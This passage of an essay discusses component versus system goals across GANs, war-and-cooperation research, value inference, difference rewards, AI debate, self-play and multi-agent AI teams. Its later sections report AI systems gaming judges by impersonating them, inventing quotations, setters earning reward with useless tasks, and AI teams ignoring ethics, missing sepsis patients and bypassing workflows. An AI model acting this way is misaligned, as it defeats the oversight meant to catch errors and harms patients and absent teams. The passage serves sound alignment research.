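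The method was tested on a simulated wildlife reserve, with a ranger patrol as the leader and poachers as the follower. Over 50 runs, it roughly matched or beat every alternative, including patrols chosen at random each time, one random patrol policy repeated throughout, and methods that learn from players who have already reached equilibrium. The conditions were favourable, because the simulated poachers responded to each patrol as the method assumes, and the method was given the features of the reserve that might matter to them. Real poachers might realise that some patrols were experiments and lie low until they were over.

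Varying the policy also helps with agents that make no mistakes. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a learner who works with a partner whose reward it doesn't know. The learner keeps a candidate reward only if the partner's response to every policy tried so far is optimal under it, so each new policy can rule out more candidates. The learner can't distinguish a reward from the same reward multiplied by a positive number or with a constant added, but those differences don't matter.

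### Which disputes this can settle

Experiments like these can refute some claims about a generator's goal. In the three-picture example, every picture scores one half once the generator matches the photographs. The generator's output is then consistent with aiming to raise its score, aiming to lower it, aiming to match the photographs, or having no aim regarding scores at all. Suppose an experimenter raises C's score to 0.6, fixes the other scores at one half and continues training. A generator that aimed to raise its score would produce more of C, one that aimed to lower it would produce less, and one that aimed to match the photographs would not change its output.

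An ordinary generator would produce more of C, because that lowers its loss. Behaviour can therefore show that the generator by itself does not aim to make good images. The collapses that Chi and colleagues and Hong and colleagues found with frozen evaluators are evidence against the corresponding claim about language models.

This test cannot rule out Tyre's version of the good-images reading. On that version, the discriminator holds half of the generator's value, so an experimenter who alters the scores also alters what the generator values, and the generator should drift towards C. The fooling reading predicts the same drift, and the same response as Tyre's version to every other discriminator, so no experiment of this kind can decide between them.

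If the goal belongs to the whole system, the pair's output should follow new photographs once both networks have adjusted. This is compatible with the drift towards C. Behaviour can show how well each description predicts, and under which changes, but not that only one of them describes a real goal.

Behaviour reveals even less about what a component was selected or designed to do. Two generators with the same parameters and training rule will respond identically to everything, even if one engineer kept hers to make portraits and another kept his to supply practice forgeries for a detector. Removing the opposing part can also mislead observers about a component's function. For example, mice without a working *Igf2r* are oversized, but their size is a misleading guide to the function of *Igf2*.

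The experiments also don't determine where to draw the boundary. Bergerault and colleagues' method starts with a leader and a follower, and somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as the follower. If we treat the cabinet with the heater and cooler as the follower and vary the weather, we will find that the cabinet aims for 20 degrees. To learn that the heater aims for 25, we would have to open the cabinet and change what the cooler does.

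## Human values and the surroundings that shape them

Over the past few centuries, people in rich countries have removed much of what used to oppose them, including hunger and armed raids for most of them, and Tyre suspects that they lost something valuable along with the danger. The idea comes from the journalist Sebastian Junger, who thinks that people switch between two modes. When food is short or an enemy is close, everyone's survival depends on the group, so people share what they have and take risks for each other. In safer times, people do better by attending to their own projects, and some have time to invent things like the bow and arrow. Junger argues that in small traditional societies, danger came and went often enough to keep most people somewhere in between. Modern societies have dealt with most physical threats, so their members rarely switch back to the first mode.

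Junger thinks natural disasters have the same effect as war. In a passage quoted in The Federalist's *Can Tribalism Transcend Political Divisions and Create Solidarity* (2016), he writes that catastrophes "turn back the clock on ten thousand years of social evolution". Tyre, who usually prefers to work on ideas alone, noticed something similar at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and began to feel like one node in a network, passing on whatever useful information came in.

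If people value a sense of community, Tyre argues, then this part of their values isn't contained in them alone. It arises from their pulling against their circumstances, and they may have damaged it by improving those circumstances. The argument involves three claims that need separate support:

- People behave more cooperatively in danger.
- Cooperating in this way makes them feel better, at least in some respects.
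- Part of what they value lies in the danger, or in their struggle against it.

### Cooperation after war

Much of the evidence on behaviour comes from war. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues reanalysed data from 16 papers on conflicts in Sierra Leone, Uganda, Nepal and elsewhere in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016). Most of these papers compared people who had suffered different amounts of violence in the same war, adjusting where possible for things like wealth that might have made some households targets. On an index of all the cooperation measures, people who had experienced violence scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher. The difference is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the more affected group would outscore a random person from the other about 52% of the time.

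The difference was larger when people dealt with their own group. In an experiment in Sierra Leone, people anonymously divided rewards with someone from their own village or a distant one. Eight years after the war, those who had directly experienced violence were 23 percentage points less selfish towards fellow villagers, but no less selfish towards people from the distant village. Another study found the same pattern in how young street footballers treated teammates and opponents, and those who had seen more violence also received more yellow and red cards. Across all the experimental games, Bauer and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.24 to 0.25 standard deviations towards a person's own group and 0.04 towards outsiders, though only four results covered outsiders.

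In Tajikistan's civil war, neighbours often fought each other. People who had experienced violence trusted anonymous fellow villagers less, especially where the opposing sides lived side by side. Yet they were more likely to join local groups, perhaps because they could choose whom to associate with. FREE Policy Briefs (2025) describes a similar pattern in Kosovo, where researchers found that violence reduced trust but increased political participation.

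*Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025) is a much larger analysis of 172 studies from more than 50 countries. About a quarter of the studies were quasi-experimental, meaning that something close to chance determined who experienced violence. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations. Asterisks mark estimates that are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

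| Outcome | All studies | Quasi-experimental studies |
|---|---|---|
| Joining social groups | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Political participation | 0.06 | 0.04* |
| Altruism | 0.05* | Below 0* |
| Trust in people generally | About 0* | About 0* |
| Voting | About 0* | About 0* |
| Identifying with one's own group | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Hostility towards wartime enemies | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Feeling threatened by wartime enemies | 0.08 | 0.09 |

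Even the result for joining groups is uncertain. The effect was larger when people reported their own exposure to violence than when researchers used other records, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The increase in hostility remained significant after the same correction. So war seems to strengthen people's ties to their own side more reliably than it makes them generous.

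*Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* describes a natural experiment among Turkish conscripts that separates the effects of violence on a person from the effects of war on the place where that person lives. The conscripts had no special need for their neighbours' help or protection. Violence alone made them more parochial, meaning more inclined to favour their own group, but not more cooperative. Kibris, Pickard and Uler found much the same with donations in *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*. People who had experienced armed conflict gave about as much as others to their own group and less to outsiders. *War exposure, altruism and the recalibration of welfare tradeoffs* reports that among 1,521 refugees from Syria and Iraq, war exposure increased bias against the kinds of people they associated with threat, including outsiders, men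 and the young.

Where war increases cooperation, part of the reason may be that people need each other more. Bauer and colleagues point out that war destroys savings and makes the streets less safe, so victims have more to gain from good relations with their neighbours. In the terms used for the chess player, their aims could stay the same while the best way to achieve them changes. But need can't easily explain generosity in an anonymous game with no second round, unless people carry habits from daily life into the game. Bauer and colleagues don't think the evidence settles whether war changes people's preferences or only their incentives and beliefs.

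### Whether the switch turns off again

If Junger is right about a switch, people should turn back to their own interests once they are safe. Most of the war studies can't show this because they measured people only after the fighting. Half of the studies in Barceló's collection measured them between 4 and 22 years after the violence. Bauer and colleagues found no sign that the effects faded with time, which looks more like a lasting change than a switch.

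The closest thing to a direct test is a study of 50 older people in Israel, who played bargaining and trust games before, during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah. During the war, they were temporarily more willing to reward cooperation and to punish people who didn't cooperate. This fits Junger's account, but the sample was small, and the researchers couldn't rule out other causes that coincided with the war.

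Comparing victims with their neighbours also leaves part of Junger's claim untested, because he contrasts whole societies in danger with whole societies in plenty, and the neighbours lived through the war too. If a war made everyone in a village equally cooperative, a comparison within the village would show no effect. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the effect on society as a whole with their data.

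It is also unclear how far the results extend to other dangers. Bauer and colleagues found effects of about the same size among victims of crime, so the effects may not require war. But crime, like war, involves people who mean harm. Floods and viruses don't, so they might bring people together without giving them an enemy to hate. Tyre's experience of the pandemic is consistent with this, but it is one person's recollection.

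### Hardship and wellbeing

Junger bases his case that danger can be good for people partly on interviews. He found people who, years after brutal wars, were nostalgic for what the war had brought out in them, even as they mourned what was lost. He also says that Israel, where military service is compulsory, has a rate of post-traumatic stress disorder as low as 1%, which he attributes to the country's strong sense of community.

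Neither observation shows that danger improves wellbeing overall. Nostalgic survivors can't speak for the people who died, and they may remember the friendship more readily than the fear. A low rate of trauma in one country could have many causes. Even if community is the reason, this would show that community protects people from the effects of danger, not that they need danger to have community.

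Bauer and colleagues describe substantial evidence linking war violence to depression and distress. Most victims recover, but an important minority have moderate to severe symptoms for years or for life. Some psychologists describe "post-traumatic growth", in which survivors come to value their lives and relationships more, though this research relies largely on case studies. People can therefore become more active in their communities while feeling worse, so increased cooperation isn't evidence of greater wellbeing.

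### What people miss when danger passes

Even if danger brings people together and they miss the closeness afterwards, it doesn't follow that part of their values lay in the danger. Someone who misses the closeness of a besieged town still wants it after the siege is over, so the wish can exist without the siege.

The loss could instead come from a failure to coordinate. Suppose two neighbours choose each evening between going to the village hall and staying home. Staying home is worth 2 to each. Going to the hall is worth 3 if the other comes and 0 otherwise. When the river threatens to flood, filling sandbags at the hall adds 3 to the value of going. Going is then worth 6 if the other comes and 3 otherwise, so both go.

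Now someone dams the river and the extra 3 disappears. The neighbours would still rather meet than stay at home, but going alone is now worth nothing, so going makes sense only if the other is at least two-thirds likely to come. If they lose confidence in each other, they both stay at home and miss the old evenings. Their values haven't changed, and no part of those values was in the river. The flood had given each of them a reason to go regardless of what the other did.

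Tyre's claim is more plausible if people value being needed. Junger says that people get an incredible sense of wellbeing from doing something *essential* for a group, and a well-attended hall won't provide that if nobody there needs anything. The wish to be needed would still be the person's own, but it could come true only if there were real needs to meet. Similarly, a tennis player's wish to beat a strong opponent is the player's own, but removing the opponent can't satisfy it.

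### Liberated, corrupted or simply changed

If a goal belongs to the component, we should look at what a person now living in plenty would do if their options changed. Suppose we tell a lonely office worker that joining a lifeboat crew would restore the closeness people used to have. If she isn't interested, she probably wanted comfort, and plenty has freed her. If she joins, she wanted closeness all along, and plenty had only made it harder to find.

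The whole-system view best supports the idea that plenty corrupts people. If closeness was a goal of the villagers and the river together, damming the river broke the system that had the goal. But a river is a poor match for a discriminator, because it doesn't get better at flooding as the villagers get better at building dams. It is more like a frozen evaluator that people eventually learned to beat. Nothing in the village corresponds to the photographs either, so it is hard to say why the system's goal should have been closeness rather than dry houses. An enemy army does adapt, but judging by the war studies, the system it forms with the villagers produces hostility as well as closeness.

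If natural selection shaped the switch, as Junger suggests, it kept the self-interested mode for good times. On the selected-effects theory, someone who attends to their own affairs in a time of plenty has changed modes and is still working properly. But good times may not have lasted this long before. If decades of safety harm people in ways that a good summer didn't, the switch may be operating outside its Normal conditions, like gills out of water.

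On the boundary view, we have to specify who is better off. The individual villagers may be, even if the village no longer acts as one agent. Junger makes a similar distinction about freedom in The Christian Science Monitor's interview *Sebastian Junger*. He says that people released from the tasks of survival gain a vast amount of freedom in one sense but lose some in another, because they come to depend entirely on their society. This seems a better description than either "liberated" or "corrupted", and it doesn't justify bringing back famine.

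### Keeping the closeness without the danger

Tyre doesn't want famine back either, and proposes "goal factoring", which means identifying each benefit something provides and finding another way to get it. Tyre is confident that a superintelligence could find situations that create community without many people having to die.

The war studies partly support this. Suffering didn't make the Turkish conscripts cooperative, so mutual need seems a more likely cause of cooperation than suffering itself. People can need each other without being in mortal danger, and separating need from violence might even improve the result, since violence also makes people hostile to outsiders.

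The neighbours would be easy to help. A shared meal every Thursday, or anything else that gives each of them a reason to expect the other, could replace the flood. People who want to be needed are harder to help, because the need has to be real. A lifeboat crew is needed because people do get into trouble at sea. An exercise with actors in the water might be fun, but it probably wouldn't give the crew the same feeling once they knew. A superintelligence that could rescue everyone would make the problem worse, since any need left for humans to meet would exist only because the superintelligence had chosen not to meet it.

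This may not defeat Tyre's reply. Climbers choose to depend on each other's ropes when they could have stayed at home, but the dependence is real once they are on the rock. So the reply seems right for people who want company and mutual help, but less certain for people who want to do something that would otherwise go undone. It would count against the reply if members of some groups depended on each other in safety for years and still lacked the closeness people describe after disasters.

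### Preferences in an arranged world

If values depend on surroundings, it might help to study the surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed a way for a robot to do this, based on the observation that people have usually arranged the places where they live to suit themselves. Suppose Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The vase is fragile but still intact, even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time. This suggests that she has been avoiding it, so the robot should avoid it too.

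The inference compares possible sets of preferences by how likely each one makes the present state:

p(state | preferences) = sum of p(history | preferences) over every history that ends in that state

Alice is assumed to follow a version of the softmax rule, so she usually picks better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase, she might have had a 50% chance of walking into it on each crossing, so it would have survived all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If she cared enough to avoid it 99% of the time, that probability would be about 0.90. The vase is therefore about 900 times more likely to be intact if she cares. But if she never had a reason to walk near the vase, it would have survived either way, and the robot learns nothing about whether she cares from finding it intact.

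Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. The program inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, although it had no instructions. It also learned to keep a toy train supplied with batteries. Methods that only penalise change failed to do this when the instructions didn't mention the train. When the vase stood far from Alice's route and the program was given her starting point, it inferred no preference about the vase and broke it. It did better without her starting point, because its inference then included routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase.

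The method also needs a good estimate of how long Alice has been at work. If the estimate is that she had 100 steps to collect those two apples, the program infers that she hardly wanted them. To distinguish what she arranged from what would be there anyway, it also needs a model of how the world changes without her.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses the state of the world as evidence more directly, treating it as if the person had chosen it from all the possible states, so a spotless carpet counts as a choice not to walk on it. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the hand-written description of the world with learned models that simulate a person's actions backwards in time. Their program could learn to reproduce a skill from a single moment of skilled movement in a physics simulator.

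Shah and colleagues mention a limitation that matters a great deal for Tyre's argument. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so a robot using the method wouldn't infer that they want it. The same could be true of closeness in a dangerous village. The villagers built walls and filled granaries, and a robot could correctly infer that they disliked raids and hunger. But if their closeness was a by-product of those threats, what they built might not show that they valued it. The robot would then help remove the threats with no sign that the closeness might disappear too.

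The method could also go wrong after the threats had gone. In the example of the neighbours, both would prefer to meet, but neither can satisfy that preference alone. Because the method models a single Alice who acts on her preferences, it would miss their preference and might infer from an empty village hall that nobody wants company.

### Looking only at the person

A different approach is to study the person more closely. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that an AI can infer many of a person's values from their other values. For example, it can infer from someone's wish to stay healthy that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, without ever seeing them run from one. In this account, an outcome's value to a person is its value in itself plus the difference they expect it to make to other things they value.

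Take a villager who values an end to floods at 10 for its own sake and a close community at 8. Suppose a close community is 90% likely with floods and 30% likely without them. If the villager knows this, the value of ending the floods is

10 + 8 × 0.3 − 8 × 0.9 = 5.2

A villager who has never lived without floods may not expect any effect on the community, and would put the value at 10. An AI that studied only this villager could report that value accurately and still not foresee the loss. De Font-Reaulx raises a similar problem with a smoker who wrongly thinks smoking is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should serve the smoker's actual wishes or the ones they would have with accurate beliefs.

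The calculation also weakens Tyre's claim about where values lie. It includes everything the flood does for the community, but both values in it belong to the villager, and only the probabilities come from the surroundings. So an AI may have to study the river to give good advice even if no part of the villager's values is in the river.

A thought experiment from AI safety research takes the worry about studying only the person much further. Someone plans to build a powerful AI to look after a rainforest and everything that lives in it, including some people. They don't know what would be good for the forest, so they want the AI to find out by examining one part of it. If that part is a human toe, the plan seems hopeless, however clever the method. A rabbit seems little better. Many people are more comfortable with a human brain, but this raises the question of why the brain should contain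 what the AI needs when so much of the forest lies outside it. If an adult brain does contain it, one can ask whether an embryo or a strand of DNA does too.

The choice of a brain does need a justification, but the argument doesn't show that the brain is the wrong place to look. One reply is that learning even one person's values would probably rule out some disasters, such as an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Another is that a person may already contain the process that revises their values, and an AI could learn it. But the results of that process depend on the person's surroundings. A villager's views about floods would change after a few years behind a dam, and an AI can't predict how without knowing what life behind the dam is like.

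Studying the whole village wouldn't be enough either if everyone in it had always lived with floods. The AI would need to compare villages with and without dams, or the same village before and after one was built. It would also need to ask people what they thought of the change, since an empty hall can mean either that they don't care or that they failed to coordinate. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that the household robot could tell Alice when her instructions conflict with what it has inferred and ask her what she wants.

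## Setting objectives for AI components that oppose each other

An engineer who builds a system out of several learning components has to choose an objective for each one. Giving every component the whole system's objective often defeats the purpose of having separate components.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes what can go wrong when a component has a narrower objective than the system it belongs to. An agent trying to save the world needs money, so it starts a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. The sub-agent may suggest plans that look like ordinary business but would destroy the world to make a little more. Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of preventing this subsystem alignment. In a longer treatment published by MIRI, a research institute, they add that an agent designed to build houses shouldn't start a component whose only goal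 is to build stairs. The component's goal should be to build stairs in the context of houses. But if it has to consider the whole house, the agent has created a second house-builder inside itself without simplifying the task. They generally advise aiming for a system whose parts don't work against each other. They also want designs that don't rely on the parts being similarly powerful, a requirement they say GAN training can fail to meet.

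Rohin Shah objected to the essay's argument in the comments on its forum version, *Subsystem Alignment* (2018). When writing a post, Shah aims only to write a good post and rarely thinks about any larger goal, but doesn't recheck every word or pack as much information as possible into each sentence. Shah argued that a component can likewise pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only normal strategies. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, worked on a model that could only choose which items to show a user, and thought that not much could go wrong even if a superhuman AI replaced it.

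Shah is right that a narrow objective needn't make a component ruthless. But limiting a component's time and tools isn't enough to make its work useful, because it can still use them on the wrong task. The engineer also needs to give it an objective that directs its work toward helping the system.

### Paying for the difference a component makes

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, give a general recipe for such an objective, now usually called a difference reward:

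difference reward = system's score − system's score without the component

Suppose two inspectors check a machine, and the system's score is the number of different faults they find. Inspector A finds faults 1, 2 and 3, and inspector B finds 3 and 4, so the score is 4. It would be 2 without A and 3 without B. The table compares three ways of paying them and shows what B would earn by reporting one more fault.

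| Payment rule | A earns | B earns | B earns after also reporting fault 1 | B earns after also finding a new fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of faults reported | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| System's score | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Difference reward | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Rewarding each inspector for the number of faults it finds gives B credit for repeating A's work. Under the difference reward, duplicated work earns no reward, and neither inspector receives one for fault 3.

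The difference reward works because the component cannot affect its second term, the system's score without that component. Any change in the component's behaviour therefore changes its reward and the system's score by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored if a change by one component alone raises that component's reward exactly when it raises the system's score.

Giving everyone the system's score as their reward also produces a factored system, but makes learning harder. In a team of a hundred inspectors, changes in B's reward would mostly be due to what the other 99 did. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, an earlier paper on the same approach, compared the two rewards in a simulation where agents chose which night to attend an event. Agents given the system's score eventually reached the best outcome, but agents given a version of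 the difference reward reached it much faster.

Components that each maximise their own reward can lower the system's score, even when their rewards add up to that score. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate this with six drivers and two roads. With three drivers on each road, every journey has a cost of 83 units, for a total of 498. A new link then lets drivers combine the lower-cost halves of the two roads. The first driver to use it has a cost of only 81, but the extra congestion raises the total to 524. At equilibrium, with all six choosing selfishly, each driver's cost is 92, so the new link has made everyone's journey worse, an effect known as Braess' paradox. A difference reward would count the whole increase of 26 against that first driver, who would therefore stay on the old road. In simulated data networks, routers that minimised their own packets' costs produced costs up to 32% higher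 than routers trained on an approximate difference reward.

A factored system can still settle on a worse outcome than it could reach. Suppose three faults lie behind a hatch that takes two inspectors to lift, and each inspector working alone can find one fault elsewhere. They would find more faults by going to the hatch together. But if both are working elsewhere, neither gains by going there alone, just as neither neighbour gains by going alone to the village hall.

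Crediting a component with the difference its removal makes is harder when that component opposes another. Removing a discriminator doesn't change the pictures its generator can already make, so a simple calculation would give the discriminator no credit. Wolpert and Tumer's full version also removes everything the component's actions later affect, which here includes what the generator learns from the discriminator. That would credit the discriminator properly, but someone has to estimate those effects and be able to measure how good the pictures are.

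### The setting an objective was written for

A simple objective can work in one setting and fail in another. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) therefore treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants rather than a definition of it. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward in places with only dirt and grass, so she doesn't think to penalise lava, and the robot drives into lava when it later encounters it.

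Their method assumes that Alice chose a reward that worked reasonably well where she expected the robot to operate:

p(written reward | true aim) is proportional to exp(β × average true value of the behaviour it produces in the training setting)

β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Suppose the robot considers two possible aims, one in which lava doesn't matter and one in which entering it means a loss of 100. Without lava in the training setting, both aims give every route there the same value. Alice would have been equally likely to write her reward under either aim, so it gives the robot no evidence about which is right, whatever the value of β. If a detour means a loss of only 4, a cautious robot will take it to avoid the possible loss of 100. In simulations, robots using this method avoided the lava, while robots that took the reward literally drove through it.

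The same reasoning applies to the reward "raise the discriminator's score". While the discriminator keeps learning, an engineer would have good reason to write that reward whether she wants high scores or wants the pictures to match the photographs. The reward is therefore poor evidence of what she wants once the discriminator is frozen. An ordinary training program can't account for this because it only optimizes the score, but the engineer can if she remembers that she wrote the reward for a discriminator that was still learning.

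### Debate

Difference rewards require someone to measure the system's score, which is difficult when the answers are too hard for people to check. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate for such questions in 2018. Two AI systems argue before a judge, much like the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. Each earns reward for winning, while the system as a whole is supposed to find the truth.

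Winning a debate isn't a factored objective, because a persuasive falsehood raises a debater's reward and lowers the system's score. The hope is that the opponent will expose the falsehood, so that it no longer earns a reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) counts a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads the answering debater to answer almost all questions correctly. Jørgensen and colleagues note that debate also relies on the debaters remaining opponents rather than colluding as one agent.

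Earlier protocols could fail the first condition because a dishonest debater could break an easy question into claims so difficult that the opponent couldn't find the false one, even knowing there was one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol makes the dishonest debater do the searching. One debater, the prover, splits the question into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then identify a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can find the flaw, the estimator wins.

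The protocol works against false arguments, but it also rejects some true ones. Suppose a conclusion needs all of 100 independent claims to be true. If the estimator lowers each claim's probability from 100% to 99%, the conclusion's probability falls to 37%. If the conclusion needs only any 60 of the claims to be true, the same change barely affects its probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for honest provers covers only stable arguments, like the second one. They corrected their definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

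*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol that Google DeepMind tested in training. One model played both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker, frozen model voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Neither reward used the true answer.

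Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and Alice kept her accuracy. Her peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when an answer key set the reward. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

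The experiment also bears on whether a component should have the system's objective. In most runs, the instructions told Bob to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. But the training still rewarded him for defeating Alice, and he learned to criticise her just as he did when told to find the strongest case against her. In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that rewarding a component for the system's objective doesn't guarantee it will learn quickly.

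Debate failed in early experiments that put no limits on Bob, who wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, much as Shah's restricted set of actions would suggest, but they also stop Bob from explaining subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting Alice reply made up for part of the loss.

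In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how well judges use debates between models that haven't been trained to debate. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding a critic led the judge to accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked less for itself once a critic was present. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that an opposing part can make a judge less careful.

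People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues arranged for about half their human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a clear improvement, though guessing between the two answers would give 50%. Listening to a single adviser didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy about COVID-19 claims by 6.9%, while one-sided advice did not improve it.

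### Question-setters and solvers

In self-play between a question-setter and a solver, the setter writes tasks for the solver to attempt, and the system's objective is to make the solver more capable. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which the setter tries to minimise the reward that the solver tries to maximise. Taken literally, this objective rewards impossible questions most. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common remedy, which rewards the setter with one minus the solver's success rate, but only if the solver succeeds at least once and fails at least once.

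Suppose the solver makes eight attempts, each with probability p of success. The setter then expects

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The setter earns nothing for a question that is impossible or that the solver always gets right. It earns the most, 0.65, when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. But the reward doesn't depend on why the solver fails. If the setter could hide a random number from 1 to 4 and ask the solver to guess it, the setter would also earn 0.65, and the solver would learn nothing useful.

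*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a problem with rewarding a task setter most when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time. A sufficiently intelligent setter has several ways to reach that rate without teaching the solver anything useful. The paper contrasts this with chess, where two players can keep improving by exploring fixed rules. It recommends grounding the tasks in outside material and limiting the amount of self-play.

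The solver improves in the intended way only if the questions are valid, the answers are right, and the difficulty comes from a skill the solver is meant to learn. Having a setter and solver oppose each other does not guarantee any of these conditions. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the setter writes a program and an input, a computer runs the program to get the true output, and a separate filter decides whether the task enters training. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the setter and solver compete over hard questions but must also cooperate to show that the solver can answer them when it has the relevant documents. The paper warns that without correct questions, the competition can turn into reward hacking.

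*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses no outside answers, so on some tasks it rewards the solver for agreeing with its own most common answer. A small model trained by self-play scored 94.8% and 60.0% on two tests, compared with 82.6% and 55.3% for a version rewarded only for correct formatting. The gain is real, but the shared mistakes that Chen and colleagues found are a risk here too.

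*CompassPlay* changes the setter's reward so that it depends on where the setter's tasks move the solver. The idea is similar to a difference reward. The number-guessing setter would get no reward if it had to produce a useful change in the solver, but someone would then have to specify which changes are useful.

### Well-behaved agents with a bad joint result

The problem remains even when the components don't oppose each other. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single language-model agents with teams built from the same model. Ten tasks called for business proposals based on cases where US regulators had alleged illegal conduct, and two called for software. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams met the business goals better but behaved less ethically. The single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point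 ethics scale, or 2.27 points higher when outright refusals were excluded.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethics because nobody had put it in their instructions. Some agents raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and stopped including them in emails. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

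Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for a solution. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445 across all 100. The agents therefore had to sacrifice one goal.

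A team of AI agents, with one manager and eight programmers, sacrificed patients more often than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about 1 point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A more capable model was therefore not reliably safer in a team, and a model's gap on one task did not predict its gap on the other.

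Much of the sepsis gap arose because nobody took responsibility for the whole program. Team members were less likely than single agents to test it from end to end, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Across all the models, single agents outscored teams by 24 points, but by only 4 once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This explanation fit the news task less well.

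Reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any file. It raised the teams' sepsis score by 32 points, compared with 15 for the specification alone and 26 for the lead alone. The lead and the reviewers both opposed the other programmers in a sense, but the lead was also responsible for the whole system and could fix it directly.

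The news task also weakens nostalgebraist's argument. The program could only output a list of 50 articles, which is about as narrow as a component's output gets, yet the teams' lists still contained more misinformation. Restricting a component's output can therefore prevent spectacular harm, but it doesn't ensure that the ordinary output is good.

Components can also cause problems by helping each other. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found that agents with separate objectives often did each other favours using only actions they had permission to take. The favours bypassed the intended workflow and sometimes caused avoidable harm to absent teams. Telling agents to stay within their own tasks reduced this more than telling them to redirect requests. But the sepsis programmers were also staying within their own tasks when they ignored missed patients, so a rule that prevents harmful favours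 could encourage that kind of neglect.

These studies don't show that perfectly aligned agents make bad teams. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses some of this research to argue that alignment isn't enough, but acknowledges that no study established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The gap varies by model and task. Shen and colleagues found that with Claude Opus 4.5 it nearly closed on the proposals and the sepsis task but stayed the same size on the news task. They found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1, whose single agents already scored low on ethics.

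### What an engineer can do

The safest lesson is to write down the system's objective separately from the components' objectives. The written objective guides the components, as the safety specification did, and gives testers a standard that doesn't depend on any component's reward. Inverse reward design suggests also recording the intended setting, such as "the discriminator will keep learning" or "critiques will stay under 150 words". Putting the system's objective in a component's instructions isn't enough if the component is rewarded for something else, as the honest-broker instructions showed.

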